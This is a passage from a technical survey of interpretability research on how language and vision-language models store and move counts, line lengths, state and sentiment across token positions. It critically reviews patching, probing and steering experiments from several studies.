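| Items in the list | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
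|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commas overwritten | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Drop, one word repeated | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Drop, different words | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The drop grows with the number of overwritten commas and then levels off, but the list gets longer at the same time, so this isn't a dose-response curve. Overwriting one, two, three and more commas in a list of nine words would produce such a curve.

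Hasani and colleagues take the result to mean that the answer depends on the commas and not the words. But the drop shows only that the model no longer gives the right answer. When the words and commas conflict, the model might give a number that matches neither. The probability of each answer would show whether it does this or gives the number indicated by the commas.

Qwen2.5 also doesn't need commas to count. When the researchers removed them from lists of one repeated word, with the question first, it answered correctly every time, but accuracy fell to 8% when they replaced some of the commas with other separators. Llama3's accuracy without separators was only 25%, which fits its greater reliance on commas in the continued-counting test. Noising the commas measures how much a model relies on them when they are present, but doesn't show whether it could count without them, as Qwen2.5 can.

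### Long lists in parts

Qwen2.5's counting accuracy falls quickly on lists longer than about ten items. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) split long lists into parts with a vertical bar and told the model to write down each part's count before adding the counts up. This raised accuracy from 38% to 95% on lists of 11 to 20 items.

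CountScope showed that the count restarted at each bar. The last comma of a part reliably held that part's total. The last word also did so in the first part, but less clearly in later parts, where the bar itself carried more of the signal.

The researchers then zeroed the last comma and word of a part together, at every layer, and the probability of writing the right count for that part fell sharply. Zeroing the pair is a better test than zeroing the word alone, because the comma could still supply the same number. They also zeroed the pair at a single layer in one experiment, and in another zeroed it at every layer and then restored a single layer. They place the stored counts in the middle to late layers.

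The maximum rule also predicts that if a list is split into parts and the model has to answer immediately, without writing down the parts, it will report the size of the largest part. On lists of 11 to 30 items, 43.6% of Llama3-8B's errors matched that number exactly, but only 13% of Qwen2.5-7B's did. So the rule fits a minority of the errors in both models, and only a small minority in Qwen2.5-7B, which provided most of the evidence for it.

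### Records scattered through a long text

The items in a list of fruit sit next to each other. Shan and colleagues instead hid up to ten records, such as a city and its score, in about 10,000 tokens of essays. For the corrupted input, they replaced each record with ordinary text of the same length. They then patched all the records' tokens together, one layer at a time.

When Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B had to answer directly, patches at layer 1 changed the error by 47% to 50% of the true count. The effect fell below 5% after layer 23 in Qwen and layer 18 in Gemma. The large effect at layer 1 is unsurprising because patches this close to the input almost restore the original text. The later drop suggests that the information has moved out of the records. In Gemma, the drop occurs before the layers that reuse keys and values from earlier layers, so this reuse can't explain it.

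Restoring only the last token of each record, ten positions together, was not enough to restore the answer. It changed the error by less than 1.5 percentage points, even though the linear readout of the running count from those tokens had an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.91 in Qwen and 0.83 in Gemma. Either the model relies on other tokens in the records, or it doesn't use the number that the readout finds.

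Attempts to steer the count support the same conclusion. In the fruit lists, Hasani and colleagues took the average difference between the vectors at two places, such as third and sixth, and added it to an item's vector. This moved the answer towards the intended number, with scores of 0.60 to 0.85 for shifts of one to four. Shan and colleagues tried a related method on the last record of prompts with three records. Gemma's answers didn't change. Pushing Qwen towards a higher count changed seven answers, but six of those fell from 3 to 2.

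The results change when the model first writes out a reasoning trace that lists the records. Shan and colleagues used traces without numbering and copied the activations of one listed item over those of the item before it. If the model has just written its third item but now has the activations from its fourth, it should list the fifth record next. Qwen did so in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30, compared with 0 and 2 when the researchers patched in the item's own activations. In 44 of the 45 successful trials, the item after that was also correct, without further patching.

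Patching the whole item, which took 5 to 11 tokens in Qwen and 11 to 21 in Gemma, worked better than patching only its last token or last four tokens. However, these patches also carry the content of the record. A model that only stores which city it listed last, and finds the next one in the text, would behave the same way without keeping a count. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that their patches don't distinguish this from counting. Swapping in a fourth item that names a different city would help distinguish them.

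The final total depended on the trace and no longer on the text. With the trace in place, zeroing the original records left accuracy unchanged at 97% in Qwen and 70% in Gemma. Zeroing the trace cut accuracy to 1% in Qwen and 15% in Gemma.

### Counts that don't reach the answer

All these experiments measure a patch by its effect on the model's answer, which can be wrong even when the count is present in the model's activations. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked small models to count repeated words separated by spaces. Llama-3.2-1B answered 8 for a list of ten. At the last position, a linear readout recovered the true number almost perfectly (R² above 0.99) at every layer after the embedding.

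Venkatesh traced the 8 to the MLP in layer 14 of 16. The model's highest-ranked number was 12 before this MLP and 8 after it, whether the list had eight items or fifteen. Removing the MLP didn't correct the count. The model still answered 8 for lists of nine to eleven items, and it answered 16 for lists of twelve and fifteen. In Llama-3.2-3B, replacing a late MLP's output with its average on other lists worked better. The model then answered correctly for nine and eleven items, but it answered 11 for ten items and 13 for twelve.

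Other work finds similar failures. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) could read the true count from the answer position in 85% to 96% of the cases where seven models answered wrongly. They didn't patch sets of positions. In *The Unembedding Bottleneck*, Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues also attribute failures on single-digit counts to the readout.

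Patching may show no effect because a late component overwrites what the patch restored. If a researcher restored the correct count before layer 14 at the last position of Llama-3.2-1B, the model could still output 8, and the researcher could conclude that the position held nothing. Using only pairs of lists that the model answers correctly avoids much of this problem, but it limits the findings to cases where counting works.

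In Venkatesh's prompts, each extra word makes the prompt one token longer, so a readout at the last position could recover the number from the prompt's length even if the model doesn't count. Lists of equal length with different numbers of apples and pears would rule that out.

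## What patching shows about counts in images

An image of fixed size usually produces the same number of tokens however many objects it shows, so a model can't work out the count from the length of its input. Images also have no commas where a model could store a running total, and many image encoders attend in every direction.

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang studied counting in a 12-layer vision transformer. A vision transformer divides an image into a grid of tiles (usually called patches) and keeps a vector for each one, plus an extra vector, the CLS token, which a classifier uses to produce the answer. Huang and Chang fine-tuned a model pretrained on photographs to count black objects in synthetic images. Each image had one to ten objects, and each object was either a square that filled one tile or a rectangle that filled three. The fine-tuned model reached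 100% accuracy, including on held-out images.

### Six patches between two images

The clean image showed a square and a rectangle, and the corrupted image showed only the square. Huang and Chang patched each object and the CLS token separately, one layer at a time, and measured the logit difference between the answers 2 and 1.

| Patched | Direction | Answer | Layers where this worked |
|---|---|---|---|
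| Rectangle | Denoising | 1 → 2 | Early |
| Rectangle | Noising | 2 → 1 | Early |
| Square (the same in both images) | Denoising | 1 → 2 | Middle |
| Square (the same in both images) | Noising | 2 → 1 | Middle |
| CLS token | Denoising | 1 → 2 | Last |
| CLS token | Noising | 2 → 1 | Last |

Patching the rectangle's tiles before the first layer draws or erases the rectangle. These two patches mainly show how far through the layers the answer still depends on what those tiles contain.

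The square is more informative because it is the same in both inputs, like the unchanged words in the apple lists. Its effect in the middle layers must therefore come from information that reached its tile from elsewhere in the image.

That information need not be a count. With only two objects, a signal that "there is another object" would change the answer just as well as a signal for the number 2. Comparing only the scores for 1 and 2 would also miss a patch that changed the answer to 3.

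Patching the CLS token at the final layer has to transfer the answer, because the classifier reads that token there. The small effect of patching it at earlier layers is more surprising. By the complement identity, the tiles must still account for most of the difference between the two runs at those layers.

### Three and four objects

The appendix with the short four-object curve also reports denoising results for three objects. The two cases help test whether an unchanged object holds a copy of the total. Layers are numbered from 0.

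| Clean image | Corrupted image | Restored | Highest answer | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle, two squares (3) | Rectangle (1) | Rectangle | 2 | 7–8 |
| Rectangle, two squares (3) | Rectangle (1) | Rectangle and one missing square | 2 | Not given |
| Rectangle, two squares (3) | Two squares (2) | Both squares | 3 | 6–9 |
| Rectangle, three squares (4) | Rectangle (1) | Rectangle | 2 | 6–8 |
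| Rectangle, three squares (4) | Rectangle (1) | Rectangle and one missing square | 3 | 6–7 |
| Rectangle, three squares (4) | Rectangle (1) | Rectangle and two missing squares | Below 4 | – |

With four objects, the answer after restoring the rectangle and one square fell to 2 at layer 8, and restoring them had no effect from layer 9 on.

Restoring the rectangle alone gives only 2. This rules out the simplest copy explanation, in which the rectangle holds a copy of the total and any one copy is enough, because restoring it would then give 4. A pure split of the total into shares doesn't fit either, because the rectangle is unchanged.

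The model could still produce these results by averaging copies of the count. In the four-object case, if the rectangle's position has a weight of 0.28 and each of the three square positions has a weight of 0.24, restoring the rectangle gives 1 + 3 × 0.28 = 1.84, which rounds to 2. Adding one square gives 2.56, which rounds to 3, and adding another gives 3.28, which still rounds to 3. For the three-object image, equal weights of one third reproduce all three results.

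This explanation works only if the empty tiles where squares are missing carry as much weight as real objects, which may well be false. It also predicts that restoring the rectangle and all three squares, the missing test, would give 4. Replacing every vector at the layer would certainly give 4, so the third square, the background or the CLS token must supply whatever is still needed to reach 4.

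Huang and Chang conclude that the count information in middle-layer objects is inaccurate. They tried 20 pairs of images with different counts and report that the pattern is general, but they used a single trained model and describe only a few pairs in detail. They refer to "the rectangle token" although a rectangle covers three tiles, so it is unclear whether they replaced one vector or three when patching it.

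### What a probe finds in the same model

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations. Huang and Chang trained probes to read the total from one object tile, one background tile or the CLS token.

Probing and patching gave conflicting results in both the middle and the last layers. In the middle layers, a probe could read the total from the CLS token more than 90% of the time, but patching that token didn't change the answer. Patching the object tiles did change the answer, although a probe couldn't reliably read the total from them. In the last layers, probes read the total from the object tiles with over 90% accuracy, but patching those tiles had no effect.

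The result for the last layers occurs because the CLS token has finished collecting information from the tiles, so nothing that remains in them can reach the classifier. For the middle layers, Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still writing new information into the CLS token, and that this later information outweighs the patch. They describe this account as preliminary.

### When the count leaves the image tokens

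A vision-language model uses an encoder to turn an image into tokens, which it gives to a language model together with a question. *Counting Circuits* (Che, Xue and colleagues, 2026) traced the count through the 28-layer language model of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using 100 pairs of images that showed different numbers of black dots but otherwise kept the same layout.

Che and colleagues used noising and measured the overwrite rate, the fraction of pairs in which the answer changed to the corrupted image's count. When they patched all the image tokens, the rate was high up to about layer 15 and then dropped sharply. Over the same layers, the rate for patching the last prompt token rose, peaking at layer 23. Patching the question or the system prompt had a negligible effect.

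Individual attention heads fit this timing. Among the heads that mattered most for the count, one in layer 18 gave 94% of its attention to the image. The most important head, in layer 26, gave the image only 3%, so it probably used information that earlier layers had already moved.

These patches show when the count moves out of the image tokens, but not how the tokens store it. Replacing every image token at once would have the same effect whether each token stored a share of the count, a running total or a copy of the full count.

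InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL showed the same handover. In LLaVA-1.5, the image tokens also lost their effect, but the last prompt token didn't take over. Che and colleagues suggest that the model never properly learned this route. But the last prompt token's final vector determines the first generated token, so patching it late enough must overwrite any answer given in that first token. LLaVA-1.5 may have generated another token before its number. It also counted the dots correctly only 24% of the time, so few of its answers were worth tracing unless the researchers kept only the pairs it got right.

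*Getting to the Point* places the handover at a similar depth. Across 5,184 pairs of images, replacing the image tokens stopped affecting a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B at around layers 18 to 22. When the model gave its answer directly, the effect faded gradually and at a depth that varied with the count, which the paper takes as a sign that larger counts may need more layers. When the model learned to write each object's coordinates before counting, the effect faded at about the same layer for every count. The experiment recorded only how often the model kept its original answer, so a patch that merely disrupted the model would also register as an effect.

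Che and colleagues also trained a probe to read the count from the average of the object tokens. Its accuracy started low and rose steeply between layers 15 and 23, the same layers where patching the image tokens stops affecting the answer. They take this rise as support for their patching results, but the probe reads the count best after the answer has stopped depending on the object tokens, as in the smaller vision transformer.

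The low accuracy in earlier layers doesn't show that the count was absent there, because averaging the shares over only the objects gives 1 for any count.

### Objects and background

Hasani and colleagues repeated many of their list experiments with images of one to nine shapes. In Qwen2.5-VL, swapping all the image tokens gave 0.57 on their causal influence score, while swapping the question gave 0.03. They then used CountScope, the short counting prompt into which they copy activations, to test which parts of the image carry the count. The table gives the average probability of the right number for images with one to five objects.

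| Image size in tiles | Copied from objects | Copied from background |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 6 × 6 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.42 | 0.61 |

An empty tile by itself adds 0 to the count, so if the background yields the right number, it must have received information from the objects, just as the unchanged square did. When there was more empty space, the background carried a stronger signal than the objects.

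The number of tokens copied might explain part of this difference. A 10 × 10 image with five objects has 95 background tiles, so copying the whole background transfers 19 times as many tokens as copying the objects. Comparing the five object tiles with only five background tiles would remove this imbalance.

Hasani and colleagues also swapped background and object tokens between images, four neighbouring layers at a time. The signal was stronger in the background tokens in early layers and in the object tokens in deeper ones. Because each patch covered several layers, the complement identity doesn't apply.

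Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, found a similar division for the order of objects instead of their number. They showed Qwen2-VL-7B three coloured squares in a row and asked for the colour of the one to the left or right of another. Swapping position information between the outer squares' tokens didn't reliably change the answer. When they also swapped it between the strips of background around those squares, the answer switched to the square on the opposite side.

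Cui and colleagues then removed the position information supplied by the image encoder. Patching the squares alone now changed the answer, but only in layers 11 to 20 of the language model. This suggests that the encoder spreads information about order across the background, and that the language model can rebuild it on the objects. They didn't study counts, but the same process could explain why the count signal shifted from background to objects in Hasani and colleagues' results.

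### Running totals in images

The language model processes image tokens from left to right and top to bottom, so it can build running totals even though the encoder attends in every direction. In images of five identical shapes, CountScope assigned the following probabilities to each object's place in this order.

| Object | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of its own place | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
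| Probability of the next number | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.49 | – |

This pattern is similar to the one in lists of words, but less sharp. The fourth object is more likely to give a count of 5 than 4, so the final count can appear before the last object. Hasani and colleagues attribute this early appearance to the encoder.

The tests of continued counting also gave different results for images than for text. Copying one object from the end of one image to the start of another led Qwen2.5-VL to assign the predicted total a probability of 0.32, compared with 0.00 for copying one word in Qwen2.5. With two objects, the probability was 0.48 when the system prompt introduced the counting task before the image and 0.49 when the question came only after it. In text, putting the question last almost eliminated the effect.

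The maximum rule fits the results of swapping the last object better than it fits those of swapping the last word. When the system prompt described the task, the rule scored 0.76 for a source with fewer objects and 0.82 for one with more. The corresponding scores for text were 0.25 and 0.54. Images have no comma to preserve the old total, which may explain much of the gap.

Dividing an image with lines has a similar effect to dividing a list with bars. On images with 10 to 20 objects, splitting the image into four regions raised accuracy from 10.0% to 50.4%, even though the model still had to answer immediately. When the model could reason in writing about an undivided image, accuracy was only 15.3%.

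### Hiding stones on a Go board

If each object holds a separate share of the count, hiding k objects should lower the answer by exactly k. Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, using a small model trained from scratch with two encoder layers and two language-model layers. The model counted the black stones on 19 × 19 Go boards and ignored the white ones. Each stone filled one token, and the model was always right on boards with up to 49 black stones, the most it had seen in training.

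Hiding the tokens of k randomly chosen black stones from attention lowered the answer by exactly k almost every time when k was one to three. Errors became noticeable at four stones. At five, the success rate was 77.2% according to the paper's text and 73.25% according to a figure caption.

This pattern fits far better with each stone holding a share of the count than with each holding a copy of the total. If all 49 stones held the total and any one were enough, hiding five would leave the answer at 49. Running totals would also fit poorly, because hiding a few stones would usually leave the largest total in place.

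Pang and colleagues attribute the errors at five stones to a shift in attention when so many tokens disappear. An even average over the board would produce almost the same pattern. The board has 361 tokens, so suppose the model averages the shares and multiplies by 361. Hiding five stones leaves 356 tokens, which makes the average slightly too high. With 49 stones, the result is

44 × 361/356 = 44.6

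which rounds to 45 instead of 44. Under this assumption, hiding up to three stones never causes an error. Hiding four causes one only on boards with 49 stones, and hiding five causes one on boards with 41 or more. If every count from 5 to 49 is equally common, the success rate at five stones is 80%, close to the measured rates.

The real attention weights are probably not perfectly even, so the match could be a coincidence. Patching in vectors from a board where those five points are empty would test the idea. All 361 tokens would then stay in the average, so the errors should disappear if the idea is correct.

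This test removes information, so it resembles noising. Pang and colleagues didn't run the reverse test, in which adding the vectors of k stones to a board with fewer stones should raise the answer by k. Their model also has few layers in which to build anything more complex than shares, so larger models may count differently.

The researchers examined a larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B, only with probes. Their probe estimates whether each token holds a black stone, and they then add up its outputs. The resulting count was off by less than 0.1 on average, while the model's own count went wrong on boards with more than about five stones. Because the researchers do the adding, this shows that each token's share of the count is present, not that the model has computed the total.

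In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) used probes to read the true count from a single token, the last in the prompt, in four vision-language models. The probes often found the true count even when the model answered wrongly. To test whether this count affects the answer, the researchers pushed the token's vector away from the probe's direction for the wrong answer and towards the direction for the right one. Accuracy rose on all four synthetic datasets, while random directions lowered it. But the researchers had to know the right answer to choose the direction. The improvement shows that the model responds to such a push, but it would occur even if the model did not normally use the count that the probe reads.

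In *NumerosityVLM*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) also found that probes could separate numbers early in the vision encoder. They link differences between models in counting performance mainly to the language model.

### Depth and direction across the studies

| Study | What it patched | Direction | Where the count was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Chang | Single objects, small sets and the CLS token | Both for two objects, denoising for more | Each object's own tiles, then other objects' tiles, then the CLS token |
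| Che and colleagues | All image tokens or parts of the prompt | Noising | Image tokens to about layer 15, last prompt token by layer 23 |
| *Getting to the Point* | All image tokens | Swaps between images with different counts | Image tokens to about layers 18–22 |
| Hasani and colleagues | Whole image, background or objects | Zeroing, swaps and copying into a new prompt | Background in early layers, objects in deeper ones |
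| Pang and colleagues | One to five stones | Removal only | Separate shares in the encoder's output |

The depths in the table aren't directly comparable. Huang and Chang patched inside an image encoder, while the layer numbers for Qwen2.5-VL refer to the language model that comes after its image encoder. By the first of those layers, an image token has already passed through the whole encoder and may hold information about every object in the image.

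Only Huang and Chang patched the same small group of positions in both directions at a single layer. Patching in only one direction is less of a limitation when the patch covers all the image tokens. If noising the image completely replaces the answer, the complement identity implies that restoring only the text tokens would not bring back the clean answer. But patching in one direction is a serious limitation for background and objects, because noising the objects alone can't show whether they hold a spare copy of the count or no count at all.

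## Totals other than counts

A model also has to gather information from many positions to work out the length of a line of text or the mood a sentence conveys. The same patching tests apply even when the result isn't a sum.

### Characters in a line

Many text files break their lines at a fixed width. To predict a line break, a model has to compute how many characters the current line contains, how wide the lines are and whether the next word will fit. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) traces this calculation in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic first published the study in October 2025.

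Each token's position holds a running total of the characters since the last line break. A linear readout recovers this total with an R² of 0.985 after layer 1 (counting layers from 0). Each token's starting vector already reflects the token's own length, and attention heads at every position add up these lengths directly instead of updating a total passed on from the previous token. The combined output of five heads in the first layer predicts the total with an R² of 0.93, and that of eleven heads in the first two layers reaches 0.97.

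Each of these heads attends to the last line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. The weight on the line break therefore indicates roughly how many tokens the line has so far. The head converts this into a character count at about four characters per token, with a correction for unusually long or short tokens. The small counting network similarly used the weight on a start marker as a proxy for the count.

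To test whether the model uses this total, Gurnee and colleagues gave it a prompt with 50-character lines and 42 characters on the current line. The next word, "aluminum", didn't fit, so the model predicted a line break. They subtracted the average vector for 42 characters and added the average vector for another number, which changed whether the model predicted a line break. Changing only six dimensions of the vector was enough to change the prediction.

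They made this change at the last two tokens, "also" and "called", and always set the count at "also" six characters lower than the count at "called". This kept the two running totals consistent with each other, which changing only one token would not have done. Patching each token separately would show whether the model needs both.

The model stores the line width differently, as a finished total at the line-break tokens. Some heads compare the current count with this width by attending to the line break when the count is slightly lower.

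Gurnee and colleagues first tried to work this out with patching and probes alone, and made little progress. They hadn't separated the line width from the current count or expected to find the width only at line breaks. They discovered both facts with an unsupervised method that splits activations into interpretable features. Patching can test a set of positions, but the researcher still needs some idea of which positions to choose and what they might hold.

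### A state built up in a tree

Some results depend on the order of the items as well as their number. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models to follow a sequence of moves that rearrange three or five objects, and to give the current order after each move. Most of the experiments used sequences of 100 moves and Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers.

The corrupted input changes only the first move. Li and colleagues restored a prefix, meaning every position from the start up to a chosen point, in one layer at a time. The shortest prefix that restores the answer shows how far the information has travelled.

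Different methods of computing the answer predict different prefix lengths. For eight moves, the predictions are:

| Method | At the input | After 1 layer | After 2 layers | After 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One move per layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Tree | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| All moves in a single layer | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

In the tree, each layer joins neighbouring blocks of moves, so a position holds the combined result of the last two moves after one layer, the last four after two layers, and the last eight after three. In the middle layers, each position holds a subtotal, which becomes a full running total once its block includes the first move.

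The trained models fell into two main groups, one that matched the tree and one that combined a tree with a shortcut. There was no evidence that the models handled one move per layer, which is unsurprising because 12 layers are too few for 100 moves. A method with a fixed number of layers exists for three objects, but the models didn't rely on it for the whole answer.

The shortcut involves parity. A move is odd if it takes an odd number of two-object swaps, and the final order is odd if the sequence contains an odd number of odd moves. Parity therefore depends on how many odd moves there are, regardless of their order. Models that used the shortcut had early attention heads that attended mostly to odd moves, which suggests that these heads measure the share of moves that are odd. One head gave odd moves significantly more attention at 90% of the sequence lengths tested. In a comparable tree-only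 model, no head did so at more than 3% of lengths.

Li and colleagues separated the two computations by sorting their pairs of inputs according to whether the clean and corrupted answers had the same parity. Both groups of models showed the tree pattern when the parities matched. When they differed, restoring a partial prefix in the shortcut models beyond roughly layers 3 to 5 could bring back some of the answer but left its parity wrong. Averaging over all pairs blurs these patterns into a region of partial effect, which a researcher could mistake for one quantity spread over many positions.

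They also tested the other direction by setting single positions to zero. In early layers, zeroing any position did serious damage. In later layers, the important positions were further apart, and in the last layers none of the positions they zeroed mattered, though they did not zero the final token. The tree predicts this spacing. With eight moves, the answer depends on all eight positions at the input, every second position after one layer and every fourth after two.

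Li and colleagues point out that these patterns are necessary for each method but don't prove that a model uses it. They also found that models trained on the same data in different orders could end up in different groups. A layout found in one model may therefore not hold even for another model with the same architecture.

### Words split into pieces

A tokeniser sometimes splits a word into several tokens, and the model then has to put the word's meaning back together. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied this in Llama 2 7B by splitting English words that the tokeniser normally keeps whole. They compared the vector at the last piece with the vector for the whole word, both at layer 30 of 32. Their score, canonicity, is the cosine similarity between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction.

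Each pair had one word that the model put together well and one that it put together badly. In the experiments on longer words, the two words differed only in the first piece, as with "ant-ic-ipa-tion" and "part-ic-ipa-tion". The middle pieces are therefore the same in both words, and noising them tests whether they pass on information about the first piece.

When Busigin and Pinter noised all the middle pieces together, canonicity fell by up to 9% of its original score for three-piece words and 21% for five-piece words. For two-piece words, the score was about 0.95 in the good run and 0.43 in the bad one, measured against the same whole word. If longer words have similar baselines, the normalised effects, as fractions of the gap between the two runs, are about 0.16 and 0.38. Most of the information must therefore reach the last piece by another route, probably directly from the first piece.

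Noising one middle piece at a time gave smaller drops. In five-piece words, each piece mattered for two or three layers, and this window came about one layer later for each successive piece. This looks like information passing from piece to piece, but the model probably uses several routes in parallel. The last piece held at least 80% of the difference by layer 2 in two-piece words, layer 5 in three-piece words and layer 6 in six-piece words. Six-piece words would need more layers if every extra piece required another full transfer.

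For four-piece words, noising the pieces together caused a drop 1.4 times the sum of the drops from noising each piece alone. For five-piece words, the ratio was 1.6. If each piece contributed a separate share, the ratio would be 1. A higher ratio suggests redundancy, as with an OR reader, because the intact pieces partly compensate when only one is noised.

Some of the excess could come from the score itself. Turning a vector 10 degrees away from its reference lowers the cosine similarity by 0.015, while turning it 20 degrees lowers it by 0.060. If noising either of two pieces turned a perfectly aligned vector by 10 degrees in the same direction, noising both would lower the score by twice the sum of the single drops, even with no redundancy between the pieces. Real vectors don't start perfectly aligned, so the effect may be smaller. Repeating the test with the logits for the next word would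 help show how much of the excess comes from the score.

An excess means the opposite in denoising. In two-piece words, restoring the output of one attention head in layer 1 closed 17% of the gap, and restoring two others together closed 7%. Restoring all three closed 39%, well above the 24% expected if their effects added, which suggests an AND-like reader.

### Sentiment at commas and full stops

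Researchers had found summaries at punctuation before Hasani and colleagues found running counts at the commas in lists. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues gave Pythia-2.8b short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them. The model then had to predict whether one of the two people felt excited or nervous about a party.

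One experiment patched between stories with opposite preferences, holding the attention weights fixed so that the model couldn't shift attention away from the patched tokens. Patching the whole phrase about each preference, including its comma, lowered the logit difference by 75%. Patching only the words lowered it by 38%, and only the commas by 37%.

The comma tokens are unchanged, so the sentiment they hold must have been copied from the words. The two effects also add up exactly to the joint effect, as with an ADDER, but the design makes this result more likely because the attention weights are fixed, so the heads can't compensate for a patched comma by giving more weight to the words.

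Punctuation mattered more when the preference was further from the question. Tigges and colleagues ended each preference with a full stop and added irrelevant text between it and the question. Patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the words when there was no extra text, and 1.15 times the effect when there were 22 extra tokens.

They also tested film reviews that the model classified correctly. Sentiment lay mostly along a single direction in the residual stream. Removing this direction from every token lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%, while removing it only from the commas lowered accuracy to 82%. The 38-point drop may not divide into 18 points from the commas and 20 from the other tokens. If the commas and the other tokens can compensate for each other, removing the direction from only the other tokens would lower accuracy by less than 20 points.

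Later work found large differences between models. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained three models to answer questions about short lists of facts and rules. They tested whether punctuation was necessary by zeroing the activations at only the full stops and question mark, and whether it was sufficient by zeroing the activations everywhere else. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of 24 in a DeepSeek model and none in Gemma.

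In GPT-2's last five layers, the question mark passed both tests by itself. Since the question mark ends the prompt, this may show only that the answer had reached the final token.

Replacing activations at the full stop after the first sentence is more informative. Chauhan and colleagues replaced them with those from another prompt, then asked about the other prompt's first sentence. In the DeepSeek model, the rate of answers matching the other prompt jumped from just above 20% to around 60% at layer 4, then fell. The rate also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, but barely changed in Gemma. In GPT-2 and DeepSeek, the effect of replacing the sentence itself had fallen by layer 4, which suggests that its information had moved to the full stop.

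In one GPT-2 experiment, accuracy at layer 4 was high when only the question mark kept its activations. It fell gradually as the researchers restored between one in 15 and four in five of the other tokens, while leaving the full stops at zero. They suggest that the extra tokens dilute the question mark's signal, which is plausible because attention averages over positions. But accuracy may also have fallen because ordinary text would never produce this mix of restored tokens and zeroed full stops.

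### Recovery from damaged input

In most of the experiments so far, the clean and corrupted inputs have different right answers. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) damaged the input without changing the right answer. They trained a ten-layer network without MLPs to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. They then replaced 10% to 90% of the numbers, but never the last one. The network had never seen damaged sequences in training, yet it gave the right next number 67% of the time when zeros replaced 30% of the numbers.

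To trace the recovery, they ran the damaged sequence and restored all the damaged positions at one layer. In a separate run, they restored all the untouched positions instead. They measured the average change in the correct answer's logit per patched position, ignoring its sign.

After the first layer, damaged positions had about 20 times the effect of untouched ones. By layers 3 to 4, untouched positions had the larger effect, and in late layers nearly all the effect was at the final position. The final position had 17 times the effect of the other untouched positions, but the reversal remained when Garg and Beck excluded it. Untouched positions start out the same in both runs, so their later effect must come from information they received from the damaged ones.

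Five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters showed the same shift on question-answering tasks. The layer where the reversal occurred depended on the task, and the researchers could locate it only roughly because they patched about every fifth layer.

Averaging per position can exaggerate the difference between the groups. If 10 of 100 positions are damaged and the per-position ratio is 20, the damaged group's total effect is only about 2.2 times that of the untouched group. Ignoring the sign also makes a patch that lowers the right answer's logit count as much as one that raises it by the same amount.

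A signed, normalised effect for each whole group would be more informative, because readers could then use the interaction between the groups to tell whether they hold overlapping information or the model needs both groups.

It is also unclear how much of the damage the model repairs. In a sequence with a constant step, the step can be computed from any two neighbouring undamaged numbers, so a model could recover by ignoring the damaged ones. When the model answered correctly, its final vector stayed close to the clean one, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95, but this could happen whether it repaired the damaged numbers or ignored them.

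### The layouts compared

| Information | Layout before the answer | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Characters in a line | Shares in the token lengths, then a running total at every token | Readouts, and replacing the total at two tokens |
| Width of the lines | A finished total at each line break | Readouts and attention |
| Order after a series of moves | Subtotals over blocks that double in length at each layer | Denoising prefixes and zeroing positions |
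| Parity of that order | Probably shares, which early heads combine | Attention, and sorting the pairs by parity |
| A word in pieces | Partly overlapping information at the middle pieces | Noising the pieces singly and together |
| Sentiment | The original words and copies at punctuation | Patching words and commas separately and together |
| Damaged sequences | Unclear, because the input itself is redundant | Denoising damaged and untouched positions |

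Two running totals can give the same readout but come from different computations. When Hasani and colleagues inserted a false count into a list, Qwen2.5 continued counting from it, so the counts at later items were building on earlier ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly computes the character count at each token separately, by adding up the lengths of earlier tokens. A false character count at one token should therefore have little effect on the counts that follow, although heads in the second layer use estimates from the first. Inserting a false count mid-line and checking the counts at the next few tokens would test this.

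## Finding the total itself with distributed interchange interventions

Gurnee and colleagues changed only six dimensions of each vector, but most of the experiments on counts replaced whole vectors, which carry more than a count. The vector at the last word of a list also carries the word, its place in the prompt and anything else that earlier layers have gathered there. If copying that vector changes the answer from 3 to 7, any of this information could be the cause. For example, when Shan and colleagues copied listed items within a reasoning trace, they could not tell whether the count or the content of the record had changed what the model wrote next.

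A distributed interchange intervention copies only the part of a vector that lies along a chosen set of directions (a subspace) and leaves the rest unchanged. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, along with distributed alignment search (DAS), a method for learning which directions to copy.

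### Swapping part of a vector

The target is the vector in the run that receives the patch, and the source is the vector from the other run. The patched vector is

new = Q⁻¹((1 − D) Q target + D Q source)

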